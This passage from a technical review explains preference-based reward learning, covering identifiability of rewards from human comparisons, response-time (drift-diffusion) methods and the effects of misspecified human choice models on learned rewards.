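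*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) applies the argument to language models. One model might write slightly better answers to nine prompts, and another a much better answer to a tenth. People's choices on each prompt don't show whether the large improvement outweighs the small ones. The paper proves that no algorithm that uses only such choices can always select the model people prefer overall.

Most comparisons can also favor the action with the lower average reward. Suppose a risky action wins 20 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses 10. It earns 2 points on average, but an errorless chooser who sees one outcome at a time prefers the safe action in 60% of comparisons. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives a similar example in which the better policy can lose most comparisons when its advantage is small. The advantage it needs to win a majority depends on the link function.

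Skalse and colleagues put limits on what errorless comparisons of segments leave unknown. They can never determine the scale, so R′ = cR fits equally well for any positive c. At worst, they leave open any change to the possible steps that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero:

R(x) ≤ R(y) exactly when R′(x) ≤ R′(y), and R(x) = 0 exactly when R′(x) = 0

where x and y are single steps. Changing 11 to 9 satisfies both conditions, whereas changing −1 to +1 violates the second if the constant also moves a zero reward, and comparisons with an empty segment would reveal the change of sign.

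Exact ties bring some tasks close to the better limit. Suppose one action earns 1 point, another earns 1.9, and γ is 0.9. Two steps of the first are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as one step of the second. If a person who makes no errors reports this tie, the second reward must be 1.9 times the first, and only the scale remains unknown.

When people choose between whole trajectories without error, their choices also stay the same under potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and under any change to the rewards of unreachable steps. Skalse and colleagues don't determine the full set of reward functions that would produce the same choices.

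### Errors as a measure of size

People who sometimes make errors can reveal more about the reward than people who never do. Under the Boltzmann model, people make fewer errors as the score difference grows, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. In the safe-or-risky task, for example, people at β = 1 choose the safe outcome over the winning one about seven times as often when the reward for winning is 9 as when it is 11.

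Such rare errors take a long time to count. If we showed one person the pair 100,000 times, we would expect them to choose the safe outcome about 2 times if the reward for winning is 11, and about 12 times if it is 9. At four seconds per answer, this would take 111 hours. To estimate a reward of 11 with a standard error of 0.5, we would need about 240,000 answers.

Intermediate outcomes greatly reduce the number of answers needed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses the fact that reward differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so we can recover the difference between two trajectories that nobody compared directly. If the task also had outcomes worth 2.2, 4.4, 6.6 and 8.8, people could compare each outcome with the next. They would choose the worse one about 10% of the time, and about 1,100 answers in total would give the same standard error of 0.5.

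The estimate also depends on the shape of the link function. With the scaled normal curve, an error rate of 17 in a million corresponds to a difference of 7.1 instead of 11. In the original task, the estimated loss also falls, from 10 to 6.7, so the risky action still looks better. But if the loss is only 2 points and the chance of winning is 20%, the true average of the risky action is 0.6. With the normal curve, the estimated loss is still about 2, but the estimated average is −0.2, so an agent trained on that estimate would choose the safe action.

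Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise don't reveal sizes this way. B-Pref's Mistake chooser, for example, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time whether the reward for winning is 9 or 11. If we add a 5% slip rate to the Boltzmann model, the two rewards still produce slightly different error rates. Both are close to 5%, though, and telling them apart would take around 20 million answers, even if we knew the slip rate exactly.

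Noise that varies between options causes a further problem. If the noise is normally distributed, doubling all the reward differences and all the standard deviations leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that choices between replies can't determine both the average and the spread of each reply's reward. Information about where each reply stands relative to two fixed thresholds resolves this, because it gives two equations for the two unknowns.

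Knox and colleagues tested learning from noisy partial-return choices in simulated grids where entering a risky cell gave one of two rewards with equal probability. They used ten grids for each pair of rewards and 3,000 comparisons per grid. With errorless choices, the agent never came close to optimal behaviour when the rewards were 100 and −1,000 or 1,000 and −50. With noisy choices, it succeeded on all ten grids for the first pair but still on none for the second. At β = 1, people would almost never misjudge differences this large, so the improvement may have had more to do with the fitting than with error rates.

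### Asking about gambles

We can learn the size of a reward more directly by asking people whether they prefer the safe outcome or a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing. Someone who makes no errors and judges gambles by their average reward takes the gamble if the reward for winning is 11 and refuses it if the reward is 9, so a single answer is enough to tell these two rewards apart.

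Changing the odds until the gamble breaks even gives the exact ratio between the prize and the loss. With a loss of 10, the gamble breaks even at a 47.6% chance of winning if the prize is 11, and at 52.6% if the prize is 9. Skalse and colleagues show that errorless choices between all such gambles on whole trajectories determine the returns except for their scale and an added constant. The result builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on expected utility in the 1940s.

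People who dislike risk would refuse some gambles with a positive average, so this method would underestimate the prize. A gamble is also harder to show than a clip, since one video contains only one outcome.

### What regret-based choices determine

The regret model passes Knox and colleagues' test of identifiability. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is 0 only if every action in the segment is optimal. A segment is therefore optimal exactly when it is chosen at least half the time against every other segment. The actions in the optimal segments give us every optimal action in each state, and so every optimal policy.

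The proof uses only the order of the segments' regrets, so it holds for errorless choices and for any link function that favours the segment with less regret and gives equal regrets a probability of 0.5. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are optimal, it also changes the regrets, so the choices now reveal the change.

In the safe-or-risky task, the risky action has a regret of 0 when winning pays 11, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. At β = 1, people prefer the risky action 62% of the time, even when they see it lose. When winning pays 9, the regrets are reversed and they prefer it 38% of the time. A few dozen answers would usually be enough to tell whether winning pays 11 or 9. Knox and colleagues' agents behaved almost optimally in all the simulated risky grids when they learned from regret-based choices, whether or not the choices were noisy.

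These results assume that people already know which actions are optimal. If they do, we can infer the best policy from their choices, but we may not learn enough about the reward to use it in other settings. The general definition of regret uses only an action's expected result, so regret-based choices in the 50–50 task are the same whether the outcomes are 11 and −10 or 1 and 0, since both pairs average 0.5.

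Suppose the agent moves to an environment where the risky action wins only 10% of the time. The action's true average reward is now −7.9, so the agent should choose the safe action. But with a learned reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the risky action's average is 0.1, so the agent takes the risk. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any data calculable from Q*, which includes regret-based choices. Wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, reward functions that fit the old data perfectly can give that action any expected reward.

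## What do response times add to the choices?

A program that records which of two trajectories a person chooses can also record how long they took to choose. People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two seem about equal. Response time is therefore evidence about how far apart the two trajectories' scores are, which is hard to estimate from choices alone when people almost always pick the same option.

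### The drift-diffusion model

The usual model of choices and times comes from psychology. It describes a decision as a build-up of evidence:

1. The person takes in the two options. This lasts a fixed "non-decision time".
2. The evidence, E, starts at 0. Positive values favour A and negative values favour B.
3. E drifts at a rate of v = S(A) − S(B), while random noise pushes it up and down. After time t, E = vt + noise, and the noise is normal with a variance of t.
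4. The person chooses A if E reaches a barrier at +a first, and B if it reaches −a first.

High barriers describe a cautious person, who answers slowly but consistently.

Suppose the barriers are at +1 and −1. To find the probability p of choosing A, we can use the fact that the average of e^(−2vE) stays at 1 throughout, because the effects of the drift and the noise on it cancel exactly. When the person decides, E is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so

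p × e^(−2v) + (1 − p) × e^(2v) = 1, which gives p = logistic(2v)

If we ignore the response times, this model reduces to the Boltzmann model with β = 2, so it is one of several ways to derive the logistic curve. With barriers at ±a, β = 2a.

Evidence grows by the drift v per unit of time on average, so its average final value is v times the mean decision time. That average is also p − (1 − p), which equals tanh(v). The mean decision time is therefore tanh(v)/v, or 1 when v is 0.

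| v | P(A over B) | Mean decision time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 10,000 | 300 |

The last two columns show roughly how many answers about one pair we would need to estimate v with a standard error of 0.1. As v increases from 2 to 3, the choice probability rises by less than two percentage points, but the mean time falls by almost a third. When v is close to 0, response times add almost no information about v beyond what the choices provide.

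### Dividing the mean choice by the mean time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned this into a simple estimator. They record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and use

v/a = mean choice / mean decision time

Suppose a person with barriers at ±1 picks A nine times out of ten, so the mean choice is 0.8. The estimate of v is 2 if their mean response time is 0.4, and 1 if it is 0.8. Without the response times, the estimate would be 1.1 in both cases.

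The estimator was tested on a bandit problem, in which a program can question a person for a limited time and then has to name the option that person likes best. The simulated answers came from drift-diffusion models fitted to three datasets of people choosing between simple goods such as food. The program named the wrong option less often when it used response times. The human data made the preferences and speeds realistic, but every simulated answer still followed the model that the estimator assumes.

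The time limit also changes which questions are worth asking. When only choices are recorded, answers about close pairs are the most informative, but people take longest to decide between those. In these simulations, favouring close pairs worked worse than ignoring closeness. When response times are included, the information in an answer is proportional to the mean decision time, so a second spent deciding is equally informative for close pairs and easy ones. Close pairs keep an advantage only because each new question also takes time to read or watch.

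### When each pair appears only once

Most RLHF datasets have no repeated answers to average. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid the problem with a loss that needs only single answers:

loss = Σ (t × d²/2 − z × d)

Here z is the choice (+1 or −1), t is the decision time and d is the score difference that the reward function predicts, in units of the barrier height. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when d equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. Since d can come from any reward function, answers about one pair can help estimate d for other pairs.

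One study fitted a model to both response times and choices, using recorded human choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. After being fitted to 100 choices per person, the model predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model fitted to choices alone. Including response times also changed the conclusions about people's preferences, making them look more patient.

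Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, first predict the mean time for each pair, t̂, and then fit the rewards. The obvious loss is (z − d × t̂)², but an error in t̂ passes straight into d. If v is 2 and t̂ is 10% too high, the estimate is 1.82. Their robust loss corrects for this with a rough first estimate of the score difference, d₀, which can come from choices alone:

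loss = Σ [z − (t − t̂) × d₀ − d × t̂]²

The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t̂ and d₀. If d₀ is 1.8 in the same example, the new estimate is 1.98. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the variance of the choice-only estimate provably grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of the estimate that also uses response times grows only polynomially. Given enough data, the robust method learns at the same rate as it would if the true mean times were known.

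All the choices and response times in the tests are simulated. One test uses images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of pictures generated from text prompts, with a scoring model called PickScore in place of the person. In a separate test with barriers at ±2.5, the mean squared error of the learned rewards was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with response times and the obvious loss, and 10.1 with response times and the robust loss. When the learned rewards were used to pick the better option in new pairs, the reward lost through wrong picks was 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309, respectively. Response times therefore improved decisions noticeably, but the robust correction made little further difference.

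### Ranking an annotator's answers by speed

These methods depend on an exact relationship between time and score difference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster answers tend to indicate stronger preferences. A group might contain one annotator's answers, so that a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's.

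Their method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a score difference of 0 at the end. It then fits the reward function to the ranking. Suppose someone answers one comparison quickly and another slowly. If the reward function gives the chosen options leads of 2 and 1 respectively, the probability of the ranking is

[e² / (e² + e¹ + 1)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + 1)] = 0.49

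If the leads are 1 and 2 instead, the probability is 0.22. A model that ignored the times would give both reward functions the same likelihood. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the usual logistic one, so the method can also use answers without recorded times.

With simulated choices and response times for artificial items, the method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61 to 83% of the data. A rival method that used a fixed formula for times did worse than ignoring the times, because it didn't allow for the simulated annotators working at different speeds.

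The method did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot replies with four annotations per pair. The researchers grouped the answers by annotator and text length, but the times still weren't a useful measure of preference strength. They suspect this is because annotators also had to rate each reply on several qualities and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times.

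Agreement among the four annotators was a much better measure of preference strength. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. Annotators' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The ranking method can therefore help with real texts, but so far only with a measure that requires several people to judge each pair.

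### Averaging over people who disagree

Response times can also help when answers come from many anonymous people with different tastes. Suppose 40% strongly prefer A (v = 3) and 60% slightly prefer B (v = −1). The average score difference is 0.6 in favour of A, but only 47% of the choices are for A. A single logistic model fitted to those choices would give B the higher score. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't change its sign, so the result still favours B.

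*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time. With barriers at ±1, the weight is 4.0 for a choice made after 0.2 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5, and 0.16 after 1. These weights make a person's weighted choices average exactly v, for any v. Averaging everyone's weighted choices therefore gives the average preference, even if each person answers only once. The method requires the barrier height, which it estimates from how rare very fast answers are.

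On simulated data, adding more answers eventually stopped reducing the error of the choice-only fit but kept reducing the error of the weighted estimate. Another test used the same human choices about money as the 2025 paper, this time with the 13,793 answers from 98 people treated as anonymous. With 5,000 answers, the preferences from the weighted estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the target, compared with about 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. These correspond to errors in direction of roughly 4 and 7 degrees. The improvement is small, and the target was the average of separate choice-only fits for each person, not an independent measure of what people wanted.

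*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer to predict a new person's choices from a few of their earlier ones. On data from 42 people choosing between gambles over food items, the transformer saw 16 examples and predicted 70.5% of choices correctly for unfamiliar groups when the examples included response times, compared with 63.1% when they didn't. On simulated data, including response times raised its accuracy for a new type of person from 69% to 88%, but slightly lowered it for familiar types.

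Sun and colleagues also claim that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is impossible, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers only a simplified transformer that averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear rule to the average. Under the logistic model, a program that can invert the logistic curve can recover the score differences from unlimited choices.

### Haste, reading and distraction

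A fast answer can come from a strong preference or from a low barrier. An indifferent person with barriers at ±0.5 takes 0.25 units of time on average, while a more careful person with a strong preference (v = 3) takes 0.33. Echenique and colleagues (2026) assume that everyone has the same barrier, but they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

With enough answers from each person, response times can separate caution (the barrier) from preference (v). Suppose two people both choose A 88% of the time, but one takes 0.76 units on average and the other takes 3.05. The first person's answers fit a barrier of 1 and a v of 1, and the second's fit a barrier of 2 and a v of 0.5. Choices alone determine only the product of the barrier and v. But this calculation assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If the second person's noise were twice as large, the same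 choices and times would fit a barrier of 4 and a v of 1.

Preferences, especially strong ones, look weaker than they are if we don't subtract the time people spend reading or watching. Leaving in a non-decision time of 0.3 lowers the estimate to 0.72 for v = 1 and to 1.58 for v = 3. A constant delay is fairly easy to handle. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving it in hardly affected which option their program identified as best, and they suggest estimating it from the data. Sawarni and colleagues prove that their robust loss is not very sensitive to small errors in the delay, but they note that for texts it may depend on what people are reading. A long reply takes longer to read however good it is, so subtracting the same number from every response time isn't enough.

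Distraction can distort the estimate more. Suppose a person picks A in nine of ten answers with a mean time of 0.4, which gives an estimate of 2. If they look away from the screen during one answer and it takes 10 units longer, the estimate drops to 0.57. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose using eye-tracking to find and remove such answers, though this would lose much of the convenience of measuring times. Ranking answers by speed is a simpler way to limit the distortion, because an interruption can only move that answer to the bottom of its group.

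Slips cause the opposite problem. If someone accidentally presses the key for B after 0.2 units, the 2026 weighting method counts it as a strong preference for B, with a value of −4. The drift-diffusion model doesn't account for such slips. It also predicts that, for any given pair, wrong answers take as long as right ones on average, but in experiments on difficult tasks, errors are often faster. Psychologists have extended the model with a random starting point for the evidence, and Echenique, Fallah and Jordan show how to fit that version too.

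### Times for video clips

None of these papers tested response times from people comparing trajectories. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues trained simulated robots, including the Half-Cheetah, but measured the strength of each preference by the difference in true returns. Even with this ideal measure, the improvements were often within the margin of error.

When people can answer only after a clip ends, their response times may not show when they decided. If the clip lasts 1.5 seconds, a person who decided after 0.3 seconds and one who decided after 1.2 seconds may both answer at 1.6 seconds. Subtracting the clip's length leaves 0.1 seconds for both, and dividing by such a short time produces a very large estimate for each.

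Letting people answer while the clips play would record early decisions, but response times would then also depend on when the decisive events happen. If a robot walks normally until it falls over in the last few frames, anyone who chooses the other robot because of the fall has to answer late, however much they dislike it. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate from the start, which is more plausible for two snacks on a screen than for a moving robot. Researchers could try ranking answers by speed only among clips whose decisive moments come at about the same point, but they would first have to identify those moments.

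## What happens to the learned reward when the choice model is wrong?

Fitting a choice model means assuming that people choose the way the model describes. If they don't, the fit still produces a reward function, often with no sign that the model is wrong.

The model may use the wrong score, for example by adding up rewards when people judge decisions. It may use the wrong link function, which turns choice probabilities into the wrong score differences. People may also make the same mistake repeatedly, which the program treats as random noise.

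Unlike random errors, systematic errors don't average out over many answers. Suppose a bias makes people choose B 60% of the time. The program's model predicts 40% under the true reward and 60% under a rival reward. After 10 answers, six of them B, the likelihood favours the rival by 2.25 to 1. After 100 answers with the same share of Bs, the ratio is about 3,300 to 1.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

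Knox and colleagues (2023) study a program that assumes people compare partial return when they actually compare regret. Both models add up one number per step, so the program learns an estimate of each action's advantage and treats it as a reward. Testing the program on new choices wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the learned numbers predict the same probabilities whether they are interpreted as rewards or advantages.

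In the walking task, the true reward is −1 per step, while the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that maximises the sum of these advantages still walks straight to the goal. No action has an advantage above 0, so an agent can collect at most 0 in total, and it does so only if it always acts optimally. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

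Advantages can even be easier to learn from, because they penalize a bad step immediately rather than only after the agent arrives late. In 100 simulated grids, a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

The trouble comes from errors in the estimates. As with partial return, choices between segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step, so the program may learn any of these versions:

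| Constant added | Step towards the goal | Step away | One step away and back | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | walks to the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | walks to the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | walks back and forth forever |

Knox and colleagues tested whether such loops predict failure. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that maximises the sum never finishes, which is harmful when it should finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always finishes, even when it should keep going. They compared this agent with one that takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. This second agent would walk to the goal in all three rows of the table. The two agents' performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on very small grids, and 73 of those differences were in the predicted direction.

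The loop test doesn't show where the agent will finish. Suppose the constant is −3 and the agent is ten steps from the goal, next to a pit. Jumping into the pit has a true advantage of −20. Walking to the goal totals −30 and jumping totals −23, so the agent jumps.

One remedy is to shift the learned values so that the best action in each state gets exactly 0. This removed the difference between the two agents in 90 small grids. Knox and colleagues advise against it, because the shift could change which behaviour is best if people were actually comparing partial returns. They prefer the earlier remedy of including segments that end early, with a reward of 0 afterwards. In 30 grids, this moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remains.

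All the choices in these tests were simulated from the regret model. The agents also stayed in the environment where the choices were made, and advantages describe the best behaviour only in that environment. If a tunnel opens behind the walking agent and halves the distance to the goal, an agent with the true reward of −1 per step has a reason to use it. An agent with the learned advantages still loses 2 points for each step back towards the tunnel and nothing for staying on the road.

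Knox and colleagues also use the regret model to reinterpret chatbot training. Developers often train a model for long conversations as if each reply were the whole task, which amounts to using a discount factor of 0. If the learned number is a reward, this ignores the rest of the conversation. If it is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. This interpretation requires annotators to foresee how a conversation will continue, an ability these simulations don't test.

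### A wrong curve keeps the order but changes the averages

Suppose people follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1 but also have a slip rate of 5%. The program leaves out the slip rate, so it uses the wrong link function. People compare each of two robot clips, one of a steady walk and one of a backflip, with a clip of a fall.

| Clip | True score | Chosen over the fall | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
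| Fall | 0 | – | 0 |
| Steady walk | 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| Backflip | 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |

The estimated scores are in the right order, as they would be with any increasing curve that gives equal scores a probability of 0.5. But the program has shrunk the large difference much more than the small one. A robot that always walks steadily has a true average score of 2, while one that does a backflip half the time and falls the other half has a true average of 2.5, so the second robot is better. Their estimated averages are 1.68 and 1.41, so the program chooses the first.

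Comparing the walk directly with the backflip would help. People would choose the backflip 90.7% of the time, from which the program would infer a reward difference of 2.28. The three estimates are then inconsistent, since 1.68 + 2.28 is 3.96, not 2.82. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is about 1.49 for the walk and 3.49 for the backflip, and the program correctly ranks the second robot higher.

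The learned reward can even rank two clips in the wrong order if people never compare them directly. A backflip with a true score of 5.2 gets an estimated score of 2.84 if people compare it only with the fall. The original backflip has a lower true score but gets 3.96 if people compare it only with the walk.

### Learning without knowing the curve

*Sign-SZPO* avoids the link function by using only the majority's preference. The algorithm improves a policy as follows:

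1. It changes the policy's weights slightly in a random direction.
2. It collects several pairs of batches of trajectories, one batch from the old policy and one from the new.
3. For each pair, a person says which batch is better on average.
4. If most answers favour the new policy, the algorithm moves the weights in that direction. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way.

The theory assumes that the link function is smooth, increasing and symmetric, but not that it has any particular shape. Under these assumptions, the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would improve, though it may not be the best policy overall.

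The chooser needs to compare batches because the order of outcomes alone doesn't determine their averages. In the earlier example, a gamble wins 20 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses 10, so an errorless chooser who sees single outcomes prefers it to the safe action only 40% of the time. If they compare batch averages instead, they prefer the gamble 62% of the time with batches of 10 and 91% with batches of 100.

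People probably can't average 100 video clips accurately, and the paper acknowledges that they may struggle with large batches. The smallest difference between policies that the method is guaranteed to detect shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, so halving that difference takes about four times as many trajectories per batch. The method also produces only a policy, with no reward function to reuse elsewhere.

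Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, instead estimates the curve from the choices. His method is for language models and learns the policy directly, as DPO does. In the most common version, the score of a reply y to a prompt x is

S(y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the policy being learned and π_ref is the model before this training. The probability of choosing A is F(S(A) − S(B)). DPO assumes that F is logistic, whereas Kallus allows any increasing curve.

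His simplest method finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. Its loss can change abruptly, which makes it hard to minimise. Another version estimates the curve by smoothing, for example by checking how often people chose A when the score difference was around 1. A third ranks the comparisons without estimating the curve.

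A flexible curve creates an ambiguity because we can stretch the score differences and change F to compensate. Comparisons among three or more replies can resolve this, since score differences have to add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 3, then A beats C by 5. Doubling these differences gives 4, 6 and 10, which still add up, but squaring them gives 4, 9 and 25, which don't. With sufficiently varied comparisons, only the overall scale remains unknown, and Kallus handles this by fixing how far the trained model may move from the original one.

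*Sign-SZPO* and Kallus both assume that the same curve applies to every pair. The confusing clip in the earlier example, whose noise was six times as large as the others', would violate this assumption. Kallus also assumes that the policies considered include the best one. He proves that his first method approaches the best policy as the data grows. He presents his experiments, some with the language model Qwen3, as proofs of concept.

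### Can a small model error cause a large reward error?

Most research on systematic bias concerns rewards inferred from demonstrations rather than comparisons. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model.

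The first result is negative. When actions are continuous, for any dataset one can construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward depends on an unknown θ, and is higher for low numbers when θ is near 0 and for high numbers when θ is near 1. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that when θ is almost 0, they overvalue a region around 1, a trillionth wide, by a factor of a billion. They choose from that region only about 6 times in 10,000, so the model is almost exactly right. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the program infers that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

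This demonstrator is artificial because the bias occurs exactly where the recorded action is. A typical sample of the same person's behaviour would contain very few choices from that region, so Hong and colleagues consider such a failure unlikely in practice.

Their second result limits the average reward error:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

Here c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves downwards as the reward parameters change. With unlimited data, the argument takes three steps:

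1. The fitted reward explains the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does under the program's model.
2. The improvement can't be larger than the KL divergence, which measures how badly the true reward explains the behaviour.
3. If the log-likelihood has a curvature of at least c, a reward at distance x from the best fit is worse by at least cx²/2. So x² is at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

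The result requires a single best-fitting reward and a likelihood with one peak and no flat stretches. This assumption is often reasonable, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a small grid, where moving up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

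There are also limits for particular biases, but they can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.95, the formula only guarantees that the KL divergence is below 300.

The experiments are more encouraging. Small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the learned reward when simulated people were short-sighted, misjudged how reliably their moves would work or were still learning the task. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The program's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as Hong and colleagues shifted its model of the players from near-optimal play towards a copy of how they actually played.

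This was a fairly easy test, because the program had to infer only one number and its model moved directly towards the correct answer. Researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour don't know which direction the correct answer is in.

### When the wrong model does more harm than the bias

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated larger biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. The program received demonstrations in random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and its score was −log of the probability it gave the true one, so lower is better. A program that ignores the demonstrations and treats all 64 as equally likely scores 4.16.

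When the program assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator, its reward estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, suppose a grid has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward, so they go to the nearby one. The program assumes they considered both, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

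The bias itself did much less harm. When the program knew exactly how the person was biased, most biases, at some strength, led to better inferences than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four possible reward functions. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged in most cases, but went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore revealed more about what they wanted.

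The program didn't need a perfect model to do better than it did with the Boltzmann assumption. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It did better even when it confused two types of short-sightedness, one in which people discount later rewards and one in which they ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

All the demonstrators were simulated, and the program used β = 10 in the random environments. Overestimating β may have caused part of the harm, since fitting β reduced the damage from short-sightedness in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations.

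### What carries over to pairs?

Asking people to compare two clips avoids some problems with demonstrations. A person who can't land a spacecraft may still recognise a good landing. The program also knows which options the person had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and others showing that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic when learning from behaviour.

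But people can also be biased when they judge clips. B-Pref's Myopic chooser, which gives earlier steps less weight, preferred a clip that earned 10 points at the end to one that earned 25 points at the start. At β = 1, a model that weights all steps equally gives this choice a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A model that also discounts earlier steps puts the probability at 99%, even with γ = 0.8 instead of the correct 0.9. As with Chan and colleagues' demonstrations, getting the type of bias right matters more here than getting its exact strength right.

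Hong and colleagues' worst-case proof doesn't apply directly, because it needs a continuous range of actions and a choice between two trajectories has only two possible answers. Their argument for the upper limit still applies, but it gives a weak guarantee when people are nearly certain. For one pair at β = 1, the limit on the squared error is 2/c times the KL divergence, where c is the smallest value of P(1 − P) across the score differences the program searches over. The limit is 10 times the KL divergence if the largest difference is 1, 300 times if it is 5, and about 6,000 times if it is 8.

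The example with the robot clips shows the same effect. The slips change the choice probability by about 0.04 for the steady walk and 0.05 for the backflip, but the resulting score errors are 0.3 for the walk and 2.2 for the backflip.

The chosen score also affects whether the guarantee applies. If the score is a partial return and the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood has no second peak. If the score is regret, the log-likelihood can have a second peak because the best route changes with the reward, as in the grid where moving up was best for two separate ranges.

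### Which errors can a model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the choice model are harmless, rather than how large the errors are. They consider an algorithm with unlimited data that finds a reward function under which its model predicts exactly the observed behaviour. For the model to be robust to an error, any reward function found this way must be equivalent to the true one. The model must also be able to produce any behaviour the person might show, and it must lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one when there is no error.

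This definition covers any kind of data, including comparisons between trajectories, but their main theorems are about complete policies. For a Boltzmann model of a person's actions, the answer depends on what we need from the reward:

- If the reward only has to give the right optimal policies, the model tolerates any noise as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often.
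- If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

The first result holds in more cases than the robot example suggests. An action's value is already an average over its possible outcomes, so a person who most often takes the action with the highest value has done the averaging for the program. The same is true of people who compare the regret of two decisions. When people compare the outcomes in two clips, the program has to do the averaging itself, and it needs the right curve to do so correctly.

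Errors in the rest of the choice model are more serious than errors in the noise. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models they study aren't robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor. The reason is that, if the person's discount factor is 0.99, two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping produce identical behaviour. If the program uses 0.98, the shaping no longer cancels, and each step keeps an extra reward of 0.01 times the potential of the next state. With a potential of 1,000, the extra reward is 10, which could easily outweigh the real rewards.

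The same argument should apply to comparisons of whole trajectories, but not to comparisons of segments of every length, which can detect shaping.

A slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions causes similar problems in their theorems. When the data are comparisons between trajectories, this error matters if the score is regret but not if it is partial return, which doesn't depend on what would have happened after other actions.

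### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better learned rewards, but Skalse and Abate conclude that an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can lead to a completely wrong reward. Both can be right because they measure the error in the reward differently.

Suppose A's true score is 0.01 higher than B's, but the program learns that it is 0.01 lower. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, since the learned difference is only 0.02 from the true one. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error, because they ignore the scale of the reward and the program now prefers the wrong option. At β = 1, the probability of choosing A is 50.25% under the true scores and 49.75% under the learned ones, so a very small bias could cause this reversal.

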